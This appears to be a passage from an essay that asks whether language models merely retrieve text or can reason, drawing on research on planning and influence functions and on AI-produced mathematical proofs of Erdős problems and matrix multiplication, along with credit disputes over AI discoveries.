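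A model could pass this test. There are about 4 billion different pairs of five-digit numbers. The 3.9-gigabyte model that Willison used as an example has room for about one byte per pair, but storing each answer takes more than two bytes. If a model that size added every pair correctly, it couldn't be looking the answers up.

Chiang also said his comparison would stop applying if models wrote text as good as the text they learned from. Developers' willingness to train new models on the models' output would be a sign of this.

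The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models do approximate retrieval. A database returns a stored record exactly, while a language model rebuilds a likely continuation of the prompt word by word. This lets the model combine things it has read into something new, but it also means we can't rely on it to repeat them accurately.

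His group tested GPT-4 on planning problems that involved rearranging stacks of blocks, and its plans worked about 30% of the time. They then changed the names of the objects and actions but kept the rules. If "pick up the block" becomes "glorp the wug", the same plan still works, and ordinary planning software can still solve the problems. GPT-4's score fell sharply, as you would expect if it had been relying on familiar examples.

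People probably also find puzzles harder when the words are nonsense, so the drop doesn't prove retrieval. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But the test shows that success on problems unlike anything in the training text would count against Kambhampati's view.

Kambhampati would add two conditions. The first is that nobody steers the model toward the answer. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was reacting to unconscious cues from the person asking, and Kambhampati thinks people give similar cues when they keep prompting a model until it gets something right. The second is that something other than the model checks the result, because models in his lab's experiments did worse when they checked their own work.

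Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class language models with writing, print, libraries and internet search, which all give people access to what others have written. They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the people who rated the model's replies during training. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the paper's four co-authors, described language models more bluntly on his website as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025).

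Farrell and colleagues claim more than that language models retrieve information. They also compare models to markets, which condense what many buyers and sellers know into a price. Nobody had written that price down before people traded, so a technology of this kind can produce new information, and so a new proof by a language model wouldn't refute the comparison.

They deny that models are intelligent agents, meaning systems that perceive and act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do this one day. An AI agent that runs a program, detects an error and tries another fix already does part of it, though a person has normally chosen the goal. *AI as Social Technology*, a later paper from the same collaboration, still calls it a "category error" to expect these models to develop into agents with their own motives.

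Farrell and colleagues also make an easier prediction to test, that models will be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or absent from it.

### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues looked for the training documents that influenced a model's answers. They used two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents from the models' training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that needed a calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

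Ruis and colleagues used a statistical method called influence functions to estimate how much each document mattered to a model's answer. Testing this directly would mean removing the document, training the model again and asking the same question, which is impractical to do 5 million times. Influence functions instead estimate how giving one document slightly more weight in training would have changed the model's parameters, and how that change would have affected the probability of the answer. A score of 1 means that the document raised the natural logarithm of the probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

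For each question, the researchers ranked the documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer.

| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | Two questions | None |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents that contained the answer to one of the steps, but these documents had little influence.

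The documents that most influenced the models' answers to slope questions often explained the method. For example, the slope between the points (2, 3) and (5, 15) is (15 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2), or 4. A page with the formula, or with code that applies it, helps with any pair of points. Such pages were among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, while the answers to most factual questions each depended on a different set of documents.

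So the same model did something like retrieval for one kind of question and something different for the other. If most of its users asked factual questions, a usage log would mainly record the retrieval, even if the model could reason well.

Ruis and colleagues examined only part of the training data, so their sample could have missed the documents that mattered most for reasoning. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums, but describe their results as evidence, not proof. They also left out the later stages of training and tested only easy mathematics.

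In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed components of a model's parameters that were more active when it recited passages from its training data. The model then recited much less and recalled fewer facts, but it could still answer questions from a text in front of it, and its logical reasoning held up. If its reasoning were only a kind of recitation, the reasoning should have gotten worse too.

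Arithmetic did get worse, which complicates the findings from the Cohere models. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic depends on specialized parts of the model, whether or not it has memorized particular sums.

Other work on small models suggests that Chiang was right about facts but not about skills. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could recall only about half of the Wikipedia subjects in its tests. In *How2Everything* (2026), researchers added large amounts of test material to a model's training data to see how much memorization would improve its how-to instructions, and the score rose by only 3 points.

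### From finding proofs to writing them

Mathematics is a good place to test the retrieval arguments, because we can often check both whether an answer is right and whether anyone had already published it. The first well-known case supported the skeptics.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists each one as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions he had missed.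 Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". She is roughly right about where the answers came from, but Weil, not the model, presented them as new. Bloom said that GPT-5 had found references.

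In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke list ten problems for which GPT-5 found published solutions and ten more for which it found partial progress. This was lookup, but it was difficult, and it was useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that somebody had already solved. The episode showed that GPT-5 was a very good search tool for mathematicians. It isn't evidence that the model can only search, because finding a solution doesn't show whether the model could also have solved the problem itself.

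By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was producing its own proofs of Erdős problems, and another AI system was translating them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Liu says mathematicians generally regard these problems as relatively easy. One turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese team-selection test, and another was open but minor.

In February, Google DeepMind reported that its research agent, Aletheia, had gone through 700 problems marked as open and settled the status of 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five of these as apparently new solutions and eight as solutions found in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives four and nine. The difference illustrates how hard it is to be sure that nobody has solved a problem before.

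*From Solvers to Research* also counts the times AI solved an Erdős problem without significant human help. In 57 cases no comparable work is known, and in 24 others people found comparable work afterward. So about 30% (24 of 81) of the solutions that could have looked new at first had comparable work in the literature.

A test called First Proof largely avoided this problem. Eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current research, so the proofs were unlikely to be on the web. Experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions to be correct, and most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

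In May, an OpenAI model settled a much more important question. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with one-unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, which most people wouldn't expect to help.

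OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers called the disproof a milestone, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). But in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood said that the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model hadn't credited. Her complaint about credit is serious, but the model still did more than retrieve an answer, because no paper contained the disproof. Human mathematicians also build on earlier ideas.

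More results followed in the summer and fall. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof that OpenAI released on November 24.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, so doubling n means eight times as much work. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the attempts to do better. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven times as much work when n doubles, which lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Later researchers lowered it to just above 2.37, and many hoped to reach 2. OpenAI's model proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so for very large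 grids, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8. OpenAI also released a Lean version of the result about the exponent, and an outside researcher, Rafael Pass, published his own proof that a method this fast exists.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a blurred copy. A system that averaged what people had written would probably have answered 2, the long-conjectured answer. The model proved the conjecture false, and its output was better than anything in the training text on the question. That is close to the point at which Chiang said his comparison would no longer apply.

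While working toward the paper's main result, the model also proved a new lower limit on the work needed to decide whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had sought this kind of result since the 1970s. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI noticed the result until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. OpenAI's staff can hardly have steered the model toward a result they didn't notice, so the Clever Hans explanation doesn't work here. That explanation is harder to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis proof, because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on it with Claude.

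Kambhampati could reply that many of these successes use the arrangement he recommended, in which a model proposes ideas and a reliable outside program checks them. But a checker can only reject bad steps. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try, so the model has to choose its moves well.

You could call this approximate retrieval of methods, which would fit what Ruis and colleagues found. But the term would then cover much of what human mathematicians do and would no longer support the claim that models can only return what people have already written. The prediction about new situations has also held up poorly in mathematics, though it may still hold in fields where answers are harder to check.

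### When somebody may have got there first

An unpublished result may still exist in somebody's notes. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof addresses a version with an added force, which is easier than the famous prize problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been doing closely related research with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from them.

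OpenAI said it started work after its researchers heard rumors that two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems that each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved. A rumor that such problems are within reach is a useful hint, and a promising direction is an even better one, but OpenAI still ran about 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars to get a proof. The dispute is therefore more about who deserves credit than about whether the model could reason.

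A dispute in biology that month is harder to judge. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

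Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If that is true and nobody steered the agents, two groups found the same system independently, and Claude's finding would still be a discovery, though not the first. If people told the agents where to look, those people deserve part of the credit. This would be a case of retrieval only if the Copenhagen work somehow reached the model. The agents' instructions and logs would be the best evidence, much better than the dates of the two discoveries.

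The agents searched databases, but they could not have simply looked up the system. A DNA database holds long sequences of letters, and no entry names a system that nobody has recognized. Finding one is more like spotting a planet in old telescope images. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did, so it is too early to judge the discovery's importance.

### Why people use so little of what models can do

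The people who obtained these results used models very differently from most people. OpenAI released the prompt behind one successful proof, and Scientific American reports that most of it was meant to get the model to put in enough effort. It included an instruction to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

Liu gives an example in which the setup mattered even more. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in geometry, even with guidance from an expert. It found one in 20 hours without help when it ran inside Pharos, a system that organizes many agents like a research group. Liu helped to develop Pharos, so this isn't a neutral comparison, but it shows why one question typed into a chat window is a poor test of what a model can do.

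OpenAI argues that people leave much of its models' capability unused. The company has an interest in persuading them to use more, and unused capability isn't always a loss. Someone who wants a recipe loses nothing by not using the model's mathematical ability. The argument is stronger when a person wants help that the model could give but doesn't get it, as happened in the British trial on medical symptoms. There, models given the full case descriptions did far better than members of the public using the models.

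In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a broader explanation of why impressive abilities can have modest effects. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change. A hospital, for example, may have to retrain its staff, rearrange their work and decide who is responsible for mistakes before a better model helps any patients. On this view, even if people mostly use a chatbot for lookups in 2026, the model may be very capable and large effects may come later.

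They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Even in mathematics, which is about as checkable as any subject, OpenAI had to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. When someone asks whether to move abroad or leave a job, no program can reject the bad answers before she reads them, and she may not find out for years whether the advice was good. The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that models can only retrieve, but much weaker evidence that their advice on such questions is good.
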